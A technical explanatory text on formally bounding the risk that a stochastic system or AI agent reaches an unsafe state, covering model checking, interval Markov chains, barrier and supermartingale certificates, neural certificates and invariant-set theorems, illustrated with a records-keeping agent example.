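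PCTL can also nest one probability inside another. An example from Forejt and colleagues requires that, after a system stops working, it will with probability 1 reach a state from which it has more than a 99% chance of running for the next 100 time units. An owner could use such a formula to require that an agent not only restart after an outage but also be likely to keep running.

For a fixed horizon, the model checker runs value iteration for exactly that many cycles. With no time limit, it needs a stopping rule, and the common rule of stopping once the values barely change can give a badly wrong answer. The records agent is certain to cause harm eventually, but if the calculation stops when no value changes by more than 1 in 10,000, it ends after two rounds and gives a risk of 0.001% starting from the normal state. PRISM and Storm can avoid this mistake by first checking which states are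 certain to lead to the unsafe set, but they can still be wrong on other models. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran both on a small example whose correct answer is 0.75, with a tolerance of one in a million, and both returned 0.7248. Value iteration approaches the risk from below, so stopping too early underestimates it and makes the agent look safer than it is.

*Interval iteration* fixes this by running a second calculation that starts from 1 and works downwards, and stopping only when the two results are close together. It got Quatmann and Katoen's example right, but needed about 300,000 rounds. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues had Storm produce a certificate with each result. A small, formally verified program can check the certificate, so the owner no longer has to trust a program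 as large as Storm. For an upper limit on the risk, the certificate lists a claimed limit for every state. These limits are all valid if the limit is 1 in every unsafe state and, in every other state, is at least as large as the average of the next states' limits under every action.

Run time depends on both the number of states and how slowly the values settle. In Forejt and colleagues' benchmarks, a network protocol with 1.87 million states took 345 rounds and 17 seconds. A consensus protocol with a tenth as many states took more than 70,000 rounds and six minutes.

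### Chances known only within a range

Nobody knows a real agent's transition chances exactly. Suppose the data show only that the backup's chance of failing is between 0.008 and 0.012 per hour, its chance of recovering is between 0.93 and 0.97, and a degraded agent's chance of losing records is between 0.0005 and 0.002. An *interval Markov chain* uses these ranges instead of single numbers.

In each round, the analyst ranks the possible next states from most to least dangerous, then gives each in turn as much probability as its range allows while leaving enough for the minimum chances of the rest. In the degraded state, this gives 0.002 for losing records, 0.068 for staying degraded and 0.93 for recovering. With a 0.012 chance of backup failure, the risk for the year comes to about 20%. The most favourable values give 3.5%, which is still above the owner's 1% limit, so collecting more data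 to narrow the ranges won't bring the risk under the limit, and the owner has to change the agent.

The recursion can use different values in each cycle, so the 20% limit also holds for an agent whose chances drift during the year, as long as they stay within their ranges. Ranges estimated from data come with confidence levels, which the analyst has to combine. If each of the three ranges is correct with 99% confidence, the union bound gives at least 97% confidence that all three are correct, so δ is 3%.

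PRISM has supported interval models since 2023. For an agent with choices, PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes queries with two min or max settings, the first for the policy and the second for the uncertain transition probabilities. The query `Pminmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` finds the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve when the transition probabilities take their worst values.

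### Grids for continuous systems

A room's temperature can take infinitely many values, so no table can list them all. A *grid abstraction* divides the range into cells and treats each cell as one state. Different points in a cell have slightly different chances of moving to another cell, so the result is again an interval Markov chain.

Laurenti and Lahijanian tried this on a single number that starts within 0.25 of zero and changes each cycle by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The number is safe between −1 and 1. The true chance of it leaving that range within ten cycles is 1.16%. The grid gave an upper bound of 24.9% with cells 0.1 wide and 2.5% with cells 0.02 wide.

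The coarse grid does so badly because the calculation assumes in every cycle that the number is at the worst place in its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, this assumption can move the number up to 0.1 closer to the edge each time. Over ten cycles, this imaginary movement alone can cover the whole distance from the starting region to the edge. Narrower cells reduce the movement per cycle, but it adds up over more cycles when the horizon is longer.

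Another method represents each cell by a single point and adds an allowance for the error, which generally grows in proportion to the horizon. If the error per cycle is also proportional to the cell width, matching the accuracy of a ten-cycle calculation over 8,760 cycles requires cells 876 times narrower. A system with three continuous quantities would then need about 670 million times as many cells. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the interval method's limits converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, so the obstacle is the amount of computing required.

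### What can go wrong with the model

The number of states can also become very large in systems without continuous quantities. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe the records agent's situation, there are about a trillion combinations, a hundred times more than in the Bluetooth analysis above. One remedy is to list only the states that the system reaches. Talele and Byl's walker has 12 independent state quantities, so halving the spacing of a full grid would multiply the number of grid points by 4,096. For the network trained with pushes, each halving made their list of reached states only about 9.5 times longer, because the controller kept the walker in a small part of the possible range. Another remedy is to prove a bound without listing the states.

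A missing event is more dangerous than a coarse grid, because nothing in the result reveals it. Talele and Byl gave their walker a 2% chance of a push in each cycle. The calculated mean time to falling was about 958,000 cycles when they left out pushes in the first tenth of a second of the cycle, and about 4,900 when they included them. Disturbances that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. The walker never fell when it received only certain forward pushes, or only certain backward pushes of the same strength. When it received both kinds, with the same total chance of a push, it fell after 32,260 cycles on average.

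The risk estimate for the records agent is just as sensitive to an omission. Suppose the analyst overlooked a way to lose records directly from the normal state, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per hour. That is a hundredth of the hourly chance in the degraded state, but the agent spends far more time in the normal state, so the yearly risk rises from 8.7% to 16.3%.

Even when the chain has the right states, the logs can also record the agent in the wrong one. Suppose the agent records one in 1,000 backup failures as a success, and each such failure goes unnoticed for 30 days. The logs label those hours as normal, but each hour carries the degraded state's risk of 0.001. The true yearly risk is then about 12.5%. The logged states therefore don't form a Markov chain, and the analyst has to add a state for unnoticed failures and estimate how often they occur.

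Adding the hidden state to the model doesn't let the agent see it. The worst-case risk over all policies is still a valid upper limit, because it covers policies that use more information than the agent has. The best reach-avoid probability may be higher than the agent can achieve, since the best policy might stop work during a backup failure that the agent hasn't noticed. PRISM can analyse models with hidden states, but its *Partially Observable Models* lists fewer kinds of question for them.

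Language models make the Markov condition especially hard to meet. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the difficulty by using the model as a memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, so Storm can check the resulting chain. The result doesn't apply to an agent that also acts on months of notes and conversation history.

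## Proving a bound without listing every state

Value iteration needs a table with a value for every state, and that table is often too large to compute. A *barrier function* replaces the table with a formula that gives each state a danger score, low where the agent starts and high throughout the unsafe set. If the score doesn't rise on average from one cycle to the next, the agent is unlikely to get from a low score to a high one, and a short theorem bounds that chance.

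The certificates that Storm produces work on the same principle, but they list the score of each state separately.

### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. The money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games is an example. If a supermartingale can't go below zero, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that it ever reaches a level b:

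> P(ever reaches b) ≤ starting value / b

A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100, however long they play.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching b. Stopping early doesn't make the games favourable, so after n rounds the gambler's expected money is still at most the starting amount. Let q be the chance that the gambler has reached b by then. The expected money is at least q × b, because the gambler holds at least b in those cases and never less than zero in the others. So q is at most the starting amount divided by b. This is true for every n, so it is also true for a game with no end.

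For an agent, let V(s) be the danger score of state s. Suppose V is never negative, is at most a in every starting state and at least b in every unsafe state, and its average over the possible next states is never above its present value. Then

> P(ever entering the unsafe set) ≤ a/b

The analyst checks only one cycle ahead from each state, and the bound covers every later cycle. If the agent can choose between actions, the condition on the average has to hold for every action.

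### Letting the score rise

The records agent is certain to lose records eventually, so no score can give it an infinite-horizon limit below 100%. For a finite horizon, the analyst can let the score rise by up to c per cycle on average. The limit then grows with the number of cycles:

> P(entering the unsafe set within N cycles) ≤ (a + cN)/b

The proof adds c to the score for every remaining cycle, so the adjusted score starts at no more than a + cN. Each cycle removes one c, which cancels the average rise and makes the adjusted score a supermartingale. Because the adjusted score is still at least b in the unsafe set, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of reaching that set within N cycles by (a + cN)/b. Xue and colleagues trace this kind of bound back to work by Harold Kushner in 1967.

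In the three-state chain, the normal state has a score of 0, the degraded state 1/961 and the unsafe state 1. From normal, the average next score is 0.01 × 1/961, a rise of 1/96,100. From degraded, it is 0.049 × 1/961 + 0.001, which is also 1/96,100 above the current score. So c is about 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, and the upper limit on the risk over a year is 8,760/96,100, or 9.1%. The exact risk is 8.7%.

Rounding can invalidate such a proof. If the analyst rounds the middle score to 0.00104, the rise from the degraded state becomes 1.10 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the c above. A slightly larger c would make the certificate valid again and give a limit of 9.6%.

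The number 96,100 is also the agent's mean time to harm, in cycles. A degraded agent is on average 100 cycles closer to harm than a normal one, and its score is 100/96,100. The limit is therefore the horizon divided by the mean time to harm. It is close to the true risk when the risk is small, but well above it over long periods. At a horizon of 96,100 cycles, or about 11 years, the limit is 100%, while the true risk is 63%.

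If the agent always stops work when the backup is down, the same calculation gives c = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ and a yearly bound of 0.91%, which proves that the agent meets the owner's 1% limit.

A table would have done just as well for three states. The advantage of a formula shows in Laurenti and Lahijanian's example from the previous section, a number that starts within 0.25 of zero, changes each cycle by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, and has to stay between −1 and 1. Take x² as the score. If the random changes average zero, x² rises by exactly 0.1² = 0.01 per cycle on average, from any x. It starts at no more than 0.0625 and is at least 1 outside the safe range. Over ten cycles the limit is

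> (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01)/1 = 16.25%

One line of algebra covers infinitely many states and gives a lower upper bound on the risk than the coarse grid's 24.9%. The finer grid gives a much better bound of 2.5%, and the true risk is 1.16%. Most of the work is in finding a good formula for the score, because a valid score can still give a bound far above the true risk.

### Reaching a target safely

An agent with a job to finish also needs a lower limit on its reach-avoid probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a score for this purpose, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. Let r be the success probability that the owner requires. The score V has to meet four conditions:

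1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − r) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − r), the average next score is lower than the present one by at least some fixed amount d > 0.

For r = 99%, the score has to be at least 100 in the unsafe set.

Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from its charger, and there is a ledge 6 metres from the charger. In each cycle the robot moves a metre closer to the charger with probability 0.8 and a metre further away with probability 0.2. Let its score be 3^(x−2), where x is its distance from the charger in metres, so the score is 1 at the start and 81 at the ledge. The average next score is 0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.867 times the present one, so from every position between the charger and the ledge the score falls on average, by at least 0.044 per cycle. Setting 1/(1 − r) =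 81 gives r = 98.8% as a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches the charger before the ledge. The exact probability is 99.6%.

The proof that the four conditions are enough follows the score until something decisive happens.

1. Freeze the score at 0 once the agent reaches the target, or at 1/(1 − r) if the score gets that high first. Freezing can only lower the score at that moment, so the frozen score is still a supermartingale.
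2. Until it freezes, the score loses at least d per cycle on average. It starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so the average time until it freezes is at most 1/d cycles. It therefore freezes sooner or later with probability 1. (The paper leaves out the division by d, which doesn't affect this conclusion.)
3. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it freezes at 1/(1 − r) is at most 1 − r.
4. With probability at least r, it therefore freezes at 0. The agent has then reached the target without its score ever getting as high as in the unsafe set, so it never entered that set.

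The fixed fall d rules out a robot that never moves, which could otherwise keep a score of 1 forever and meet every other condition. If the owner cares only about safety, the analyst can drop the target and set d to zero, which gives the ordinary barrier function. The four conditions don't cover what happens after the agent reaches the target, which needs a separate argument.

The base of 3 was a compromise. A base of 3.9 improves the robot's certificate to 99.57%, but it shrinks the smallest fall per cycle from 0.044 to 0.004. That smaller margin is enough when a person checks the formula by algebra, but not when a computer checks it with approximations.

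### Training a neural network to find the score

A person can guess the formula for a robot on a line. For harder systems, engineers first used *sum-of-squares* programming, which relies on the fact that a sum of squared polynomials can't be negative. Each condition on the score requires some expression to be nonnegative, so a computer can search for polynomial coefficients that make these expressions sums of squares. The method requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out neural controllers and even the sine in a pendulum's equations.

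Žikelić and colleagues used a neural network as the score instead. Their program works in a loop:

1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for being in the target and a penalty for being in the unsafe set.
2. Train a second network to compute the score. The training penalises violations of the four conditions at a collection of sample states. The controller goes on learning too, so its behaviour can become easier to certify.
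3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, add the offending states to the samples, train again and use a finer grid. If time runs out, return "unknown".

Step 3 is the hard part because the program can compute the score at only finitely many points. It bounds the score between those points using *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05.

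Suppose every state is within a distance h of a grid point. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the score, the controller and the system's dynamics. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes the present score by at most L_V × h. It changes the controller's action by at most L_π × h, the next state by at most L_f × (1 + L_π) × h, and the next score by at most L_V times that. The score therefore falls at every nearby state if, at the grid point itself,

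> average next score < present score − h × K, where K = L_V × (L_f × (1 + L_π) + 1)

The program also needs an upper limit on the average next score. It divides the possible disturbances into small ranges, computes an upper limit on the next score for each range, and averages these limits, weighted by the probability of each range.

Since the guarantee depends only on the check, bad training can waste time but can't produce a false certificate. Unlike the grids in the previous section, this one checks only a single cycle, so the error doesn't accumulate and a longer horizon doesn't require smaller cells. The proof uses no random samples, so δ is zero. But the assumptions A are demanding. The analyst has to know the system's equations and the distribution of its disturbances, and nobody knows these for a language-model agent.

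In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks: controlling a linear system with two state variables, balancing a pendulum upright under random disturbances, and steering to a target past two obstacles. For comparison, they also trained a score only to prove that the system reaches the target, then used the safety bound that score gave.

| Task | Safety read off afterwards | Safety included in training |
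|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no certificate | 90.4% |

These are the highest reach-avoid probabilities that the program could prove, and the true ones may be higher.

A finished controller is harder to certify if it can't be altered. A second experiment started from controllers trained with only a fifth of the usual reinforcement learning. Without changing the controllers, the program found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could retrain them, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

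A lower bound of 93.3% on the chance that a job succeeds is too weak for an agent that repeats the job. Over ten independent jobs, it guarantees only about a 50% chance that all succeed.

### From 90% to 99.9999%

The third condition makes higher probabilities hard to prove. At r = 90%, the score has to rise from 1 at the start to 10 in the unsafe set, and at r = 99.9999% it has to rise to a million over the same distance. If that distance is one unit, the score's Lipschitz constant must be at least 9 in the first case and 999,999 in the second. Near the start the score is at most about 1, so it can't fall by more than that in one cycle, and h × K has to be smaller still. The grid spacing must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the allowed failure probability.

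Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, trained the network to output the logarithm of the score. Call this W. It has to be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − r)) in the unsafe set, and the fourth condition becomes

> ln(average of e^W over the next states) ≤ W − d

If W meets these conditions, e^W is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof still applies. But W has to rise only to 2.3 for r = 90% and to 13.8 for r = 99.9999%, so proving a failure probability 100,000 times smaller requires a rise only six times as large. In one numerical example with r = 99.99%, the logarithmic check works on a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction.

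The other improvement was a tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constants. Computing a network's exact constant is intractable, so the usual method multiplies together a limit for each layer, which assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by how much it can affect the output and use the fact that common activation functions partly pass their input straight through. This reduced the limit from 10 to 4 for a small example network.

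They ran each task ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted a task as solved if at least eight runs finished. Their program certified 99.9999% on all four tasks that had two state variables, with average times between 42 and 175 seconds. Their own version of the 2022 method reached 99.9% on the simplest task but only 80% on the pendulum and collision avoidance, and it solved nothing on a harder layout of the linear system.

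If each job starts in a certified state and has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the union bound limits the chance of any failure in 10,000 jobs to 1%. This guarantee is useful for a working machine if the equations describe the machine accurately enough. A one-in-a-million bound gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important.

### Scores that change with time

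A fixed score can give a needlessly loose bound over a finite horizon. For the number that has to stay between −1 and 1, the score x⁴ has the advantage of being much lower than x² near the start, but it rises by 0.06 per cycle at the edge of the safe range. Because c has to cover the worst state, the ten-cycle limit comes to 61%, even though the number rarely gets near the edge.

The remedy is a score that also depends on how many cycles remain. If the random changes follow a bell curve, an analyst can use

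> V(x, k) = x⁴ + 0.06kx² + 0.0003k²

with k cycles left. This is the expected value of x⁴ after k more cycles, so on average it neither rises nor falls. At the start it is at most 0.071, which gives a limit of 7.1%, less than half of what x² gave.

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) develop this idea for reach-avoid problems in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*. They reverse the score, so a high value means a good chance of success. Their certificate has one polynomial for each number of cycles left, and each is a simplified version of a row in the value-iteration table. A polynomial can't match the true probabilities exactly because, for instance, it can't jump from 1 at the edge of the target to a lower value just outside. The conditions therefore include small allowances for error, which the certificate subtracts from the final probability.

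Mazouz and colleagues estimate that with a separate polynomial for every cycle, the worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of polynomials. Compared with a single fixed polynomial, 24 hourly cycles would need about 16,000 times as much computation in the worst case, and a year of hourly cycles nearly 700 billion times as much. The method therefore suits a short task much better than months of operation. In their benchmarks, several simple polynomials often gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than one complicated polynomial.

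### Between one cycle and the next

All the certificates so far check the state once per cycle. A physical machine also moves between checks, so it may enter the unsafe set and leave again before the next one. If the number in the example drifts continuously with the same overall spread, its chance of leaving the safe range at some point during the ten cycles is about 1.8%, compared with a 1.16% chance of being outside the range at one or more of the end-of-cycle checks.

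Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, built the first neural certificates with formal guarantees for random systems in continuous time. They replace the change in the score over a cycle with its expected rate of change at each instant. For a single quantity that moves at average speed f and has random motion of strength g, that rate is

> f × V′ + ½ × g² × V″

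where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives of the score. The second term is the effect of the noise. It is why x² rose by 0.01 per cycle even though the number was as likely to go up as down. Outside the target, the rate has to be negative wherever the score is below its level in the unsafe set. The final limit is again the starting score divided by the unsafe score.

The second derivatives make checking harder because the computed bounds on them are loose. When a grid cell fails the check, the program halves it along every dimension and checks the smaller cells. Neustroev and colleagues certified two systems, each with two state variables: a pendulum with a neural controller and a random process common in financial models.

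### What a failed search means

If the program returns "unknown", the system may be unsafe, the search may have missed a certificate that exists, or the system may be safe but have no certificate of the required form. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) rules out the last possibility for a broad class of systems.

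In their simplest form, the conditions use a success score v and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The score is at least r in every starting state, at most 1 in the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. In the remaining states, v is at most γ times its average next value. The discount serves the same purpose as the fixed fall d. If an agent runs forever without reaching the target, its score is multiplied by γ in every cycle, so its contribution to the claimed probability shrinks to zero.

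Earlier work showed that some score meets these conditions if the true reach-avoid probability is above r from every starting state. But that score might have jumps, which polynomials and ordinary neural networks can't approximate closely. Xue adds one more adjustable constant to the conditions and proves that a continuous score, and even a polynomial one, then exists. The proof requires a bounded safe set and disturbances spread out enough that no tiny region receives a large share of the probability. Noise with a bounded density, added to every state variable, satisfies the second requirement.

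For polynomial systems whose regions have suitable polynomial descriptions, a sum-of-squares search will therefore succeed eventually if it keeps raising the degree. The theorem gives no upper limit on the degree required, so failure at degree 6, for example, doesn't rule out success at a higher degree. If the true probability is below r, the search can go on forever.

Trying to prove that the system misses its safety requirement can settle some of these cases. Most barrier functions give only an upper bound on the risk. Xue and colleagues reverse the inequalities to get an upper bound on the chance of staying safe over a finite horizon. If that bound is below what the owner requires, the system fails the requirement and the owner can stop looking for a certificate. The new conditions also remove the earlier need for a bounded score, which ruled out every non-constant polynomial when the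 state could be arbitrarily large.

### Why extra dimensions are expensive

The neural certificates above all cover systems with very few state variables. Badings and colleagues certified a bound of 99.9999% for one system with three variables and 99.99% for another. For their largest system, which had four, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

A grid of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe each state. At 100 points per quantity, two quantities require 10,000 points and four require 100 million. Talele and Byl's simulated walker has 12 quantities, so it would require 10²⁴. Refining only the cells that fail helps, but each added quantity still doubles the number of pieces a refined cell splits into.

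The number of terms in a polynomial grows more slowly than the grid as quantities are added. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms in two quantities and 1,820 in twelve. Mazouz and colleagues put the worst-case computation for a sum-of-squares search at roughly the cube of the number of terms, so going from two quantities to twelve multiplies the computation by about 1.8 million, whereas the grid becomes 10²⁰ times larger. But a degree of 4 may be too low to give a useful bound, and raising it to 8 with twelve quantities increases the number of terms to 125,970.

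## Guarantees that have no end date

Some of the certificates in the previous section had no time limit. The records agent can't have a useful certificate of this kind, because it is certain to lose records eventually. In a broad class of systems that follow the same rules in every cycle, a system can stay safe forever only if the safe set contains a region that it can't leave.

### The invariant-set theorem

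A *robust invariant set* is a set of states that the system can't leave under any disturbance the model allows. The harbour from the first section is one if no wave can rise above its wall.

Wu and colleagues prove that lasting safety depends on such a set. In their model, the same continuous function gives the next state in every cycle, from the present state and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution over a bounded range, and every part of that range has some probability (mathematicians say that the distribution has *full support*). The safe set is *compact*, meaning that it has a finite extent and includes its own edge. Under these assumptions, two statements are equivalent:

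1. The safe set contains a robust invariant set with at least one state in it.
2. From at least one starting state, the system has a chance above zero of staying safe forever.

The first clearly implies the second. The proof of the converse takes four steps.

1. Let V(x) be the chance of staying safe forever from state x. Because the safe set is compact and the dynamics are continuous, some state has the highest value of V. Call that value m, and suppose it is above zero.
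2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, where any state outside the safe set counts as zero. In a state where V equals m, this average is m, but none of the values in it can exceed m. So they all equal m, except perhaps for some disturbances with a total probability of zero.
3. From one of these best states, the system therefore moves to another best state with probability 1, then to another, and so on. It never leaves the safe set, so m is 1.
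4. Suppose some permitted disturbance could still push the system out of the best states. By continuity, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same, and full support gives them a positive probability. That contradicts step 3, so the best states form a robust invariant set.

Step 3 implies that the chance of staying safe forever from the best starting state is either 100% or zero. So if an analyst can show that the chance of staying safe forever is at most 70% from every starting state, it must be zero from all of them.

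The result builds on *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012), which proved the equivalence for *absorbing sets*, the sets that a Markov process leaves with probability zero. Wu and colleagues give a different proof and add step 4. This step is useful because engineers can compute a robust invariant set from the equations and the range of the disturbances, without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

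For a finite Markov chain, a simple elimination finds the largest absorbing set. It starts with a list of the safe states, removes every state that can move to one not on the list, and repeats until nothing changes. For the records agent, this removes the degraded state first, because it can lead directly to lost records, and then the normal state, because it can lead to the degraded one. No states remain, so the agent has no chance of staying safe forever.

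Tkachev and Abate also show that without an absorbing set, the chance of survival shrinks at least geometrically. From either safe state, the records agent has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing records within two cycles, so its chance of surviving 2k cycles is at most 0.99999^k.

A better policy can't fix this. According to *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014), if no policy can hold the system inside some part of the safe set, the system will leave the safe set with probability 1 under every policy. Stopping work whenever the backup fails makes the records agent about ten times safer in any one year, but the agent will still eventually lose records.

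### Disturbances without a limit

Many models, including the heated-house model in the first section, add a Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbance to the state in every cycle. Such a disturbance can push the system out of a bounded safe set from any state, so no invariant set can exist inside it and the chance of staying safe forever is zero.

We can learn little from that zero about how safe the system is in practice. Suppose a controller resets a number to zero each cycle, a random disturbance then moves it, and it has to stay between −1 and 1.

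| Standard deviation of the disturbance | Chance of leaving per cycle | Chance of leaving in 8,760 cycles | Chance of ever leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 100% |
| 0.2 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 43% | 100% |

With hourly cycles, the first system would stay in the safe range for an average of about 500 million times the age of the universe. The third is too dangerous to run for a year.

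Unbounded disturbances don't always rule out lasting safety. Tkachev and Abate study a number x that changes according to

> next x = μx + σxξ

where ξ is a bell-curve disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The disturbance is multiplied by x, so it vanishes at zero, and a system that starts at zero stays there. From any other starting point strictly between −1 and 1, the outcome depends on the average of ln|μ + σξ|. If this average is negative, x tends to shrink and has a positive chance of staying between −1 and 1 forever. If it is zero or positive, x is certain to leave.

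The theorem distinguishes bounded from unbounded disturbances, but data cannot always show which kind a system has. In one of Wu and colleagues' test systems, two disturbances follow bell curves cut off at 26 standard deviations. Wu and colleagues certify at least an 80% chance of lasting safety for starting states in about nine tenths of the safe set. Without the cutoff, the chance would be zero from every starting state. But the probability of a disturbance beyond the cutoff is below 10⁻¹⁴⁸ per cycle, so no data could show whether the cutoff is real.

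The cutoff hardly matters over any realistic period. The system behaves identically with and without the cutoff until a disturbance exceeds it, so the chances of harm over N cycles differ by at most N × 10⁻¹⁴⁸. An infinite-horizon certificate is therefore still useful when its assumption of bounded disturbances is slightly false, because it gives a good bound for any horizon people care about.

Tkachev and Abate consider a system that can stay safe forever, then suppose that in each cycle it has a small probability δ′ of jumping to a random state that may be unsafe. However small δ′ is, the probability of staying safe forever drops to zero. They conclude that a negligible change to a model fitted only to measurements can always destroy its absorbing sets, which are sets of states the system never leaves once it enters them.

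So the evidence for an invariant set has to include knowledge of how the system works. Even if the records agent has never deleted a file without a backup in years of logs, it may still be able to. We can rule that out if the storage software refuses such deletions, as long as the software works and the agent can't bypass it.

### Finding an invariant set and reaching it

An agent can start outside the invariant set and reach it safely. Wu and colleagues separately certify that the agent reaches the set safely and that it stays there.

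The first step is to look for a function v that is negative everywhere outside the safe set. From any safe state, and after any permitted disturbance, the next value of v must be at least γ times the present one, where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. So if v is zero or positive now, it can't be negative in the next cycle. The states where v is zero or positive form a robust invariant set.

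Next they look for a function h to guide the system there. It is zero or negative outside the safe set, and until the system reaches the invariant set, h has to grow in each cycle by at least a constant factor γ, this time above 1. But h has a maximum H among the safe states outside the invariant set. If h starts at β or more, it can keep growing for only a limited number of cycles before the system must have entered the invariant set:

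> K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Requiring this growth under every permitted disturbance is often too strict, so Wu and colleagues require it only for a random sample of disturbances. With enough samples, they can be 99.9% confident that a new disturbance has at most, for example, a 3% chance of preventing the growth. The system then reaches the invariant set safely with a probability of at least 0.97^K, and once there, it stays safe forever.

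One of their examples is a point that moves in a disc of radius 1 and must not leave it. In each cycle, the point's distance R from the centre is multiplied by

> |0.5 + (0.4 + R²)d|

where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.07. The distance usually roughly halves. In the worst case, d = 1, it is multiplied by 0.9 + R², so it grows whenever R² is above 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the inner disc where R² is at most 0.1, which covers 10% of the safe area. A worst-case method certifies nothing beyond this inner disc.

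Wu and colleagues used 1,528 sampled disturbances to find a suitable h, a polynomial of degree 4. The computation took about three minutes and certified 86.9% of the safe area. From a point 0.45 from the centre, the lower bound on the chance of staying safe forever is 0.97², or 94.09%. An earlier method guaranteed only 0.97^N for N cycles, which is less than 5% after 100 cycles.

The true chance from that point is above 99.999%, because only a disturbance nearly five standard deviations above the mean would stop it from reaching the inner disc in the next cycle. The bound is much lower because it allows a 3% chance of failure in each step. The same formula requires about 68,000 samples to reduce the risk to the records owner's 1% limit for states that may need 15 steps. Extra samples also add constraints, which reduced the largest area that Wu and colleagues could certify in their tests.

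The method works even if the invariant set is much smaller than it could be. In a model of two interacting species, Wu and colleagues certified 93.7% of the safe area using an invariant set that covered 65.6% of that area, and 89.1% using one that covered only 11.6%.

### Repeating a certified job

Without an invariant set, an agent can still repeat a job that has a reach-avoid certificate, but the risk adds up with each repetition. The certificate doesn't cover what happens after the agent reaches the target. In *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026), for instance, the certificate covers a run only until the state enters the target or the danger score reaches a set level.

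If the target lies inside the certificate's set of starting states, the agent finishes each job in a state from which the certificate applies again. Counting one job as a cycle, and writing r for the certified probability, the chance of completing n jobs without harm is at least

> r × r × … × r = rⁿ

The jobs' outcomes need not be independent, because the certificate gives the same minimum probability from every starting state, however the agent got there. This does require each disturbance to be drawn independently of earlier ones.

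The start of the next job needs its own check. The conditions on the score don't apply inside the target, so a certificate for reaching a loading dock doesn't rule out the robot rolling off the edge after it arrives. The next job also needs a different target, since the robot is already at the dock. One solution is to use two certificates, one for the trip from the dock to the shelves and one for the trip back, with each target inside the other's starting set. Multiplying their probabilities gives r for a round trip.

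If each job carried the 90.4% guarantee that Žikelić and colleagues certified for collision avoidance, the bound for ten jobs would be 0.904¹⁰, or about 36%. At the 99.9999% that Badings and colleagues reached, an agent could do one job an hour for a year (8,760 jobs) with a total risk of at most about 0.9%, just within the records owner's limit. For any r below 1, the guaranteed chance that every job succeeds falls towards zero as the number of jobs grows.

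### Stopping safely

An agent can also have an invariant set if it can stop permanently. Suppose the records agent has a 0.001 chance in each normal cycle of shutting down permanently with all records intact. Its chance of staying normal falls from 0.99 to 0.989, and the degraded state works as before. The new "halted" state is absorbing and safe.

Let h(s) now be the chance of ever losing records from state s. It is 0 in the halted state and 1 once records are gone. For the other two states,

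> h(normal) = 0.989 × h(normal) + 0.01 × h(degraded)
>
> h(degraded) = 0.95 × h(normal) + 0.049 × h(degraded) + 0.001

The first equation simplifies to h(normal) = (10/11) × h(degraded). Substituting this into the second gives h(degraded) = 1.14% and h(normal) = 1.04%. A small chance of halting reduces the lifetime risk from 100% to about 1%.

The analyst must set the halted state's risk to zero before solving the equations. That state's equation is h(halted) = h(halted), which is true for any number, so solving all the equations together could give a wrong answer. Tkachev and Abate prove that for a finite chain, the equations have exactly one solution once the analyst fixes the values in the absorbing set.

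The risk is lower only because the agent runs for less time. It now runs for an average of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and each hour is as dangerous as before. If somebody restarts it after every halt, the yearly risk goes back to about 8.7%. Raising the chance of halting to 0.00105 per normal cycle would bring the lifetime risk just under 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.1% would require the agent to halt after about four days on average.

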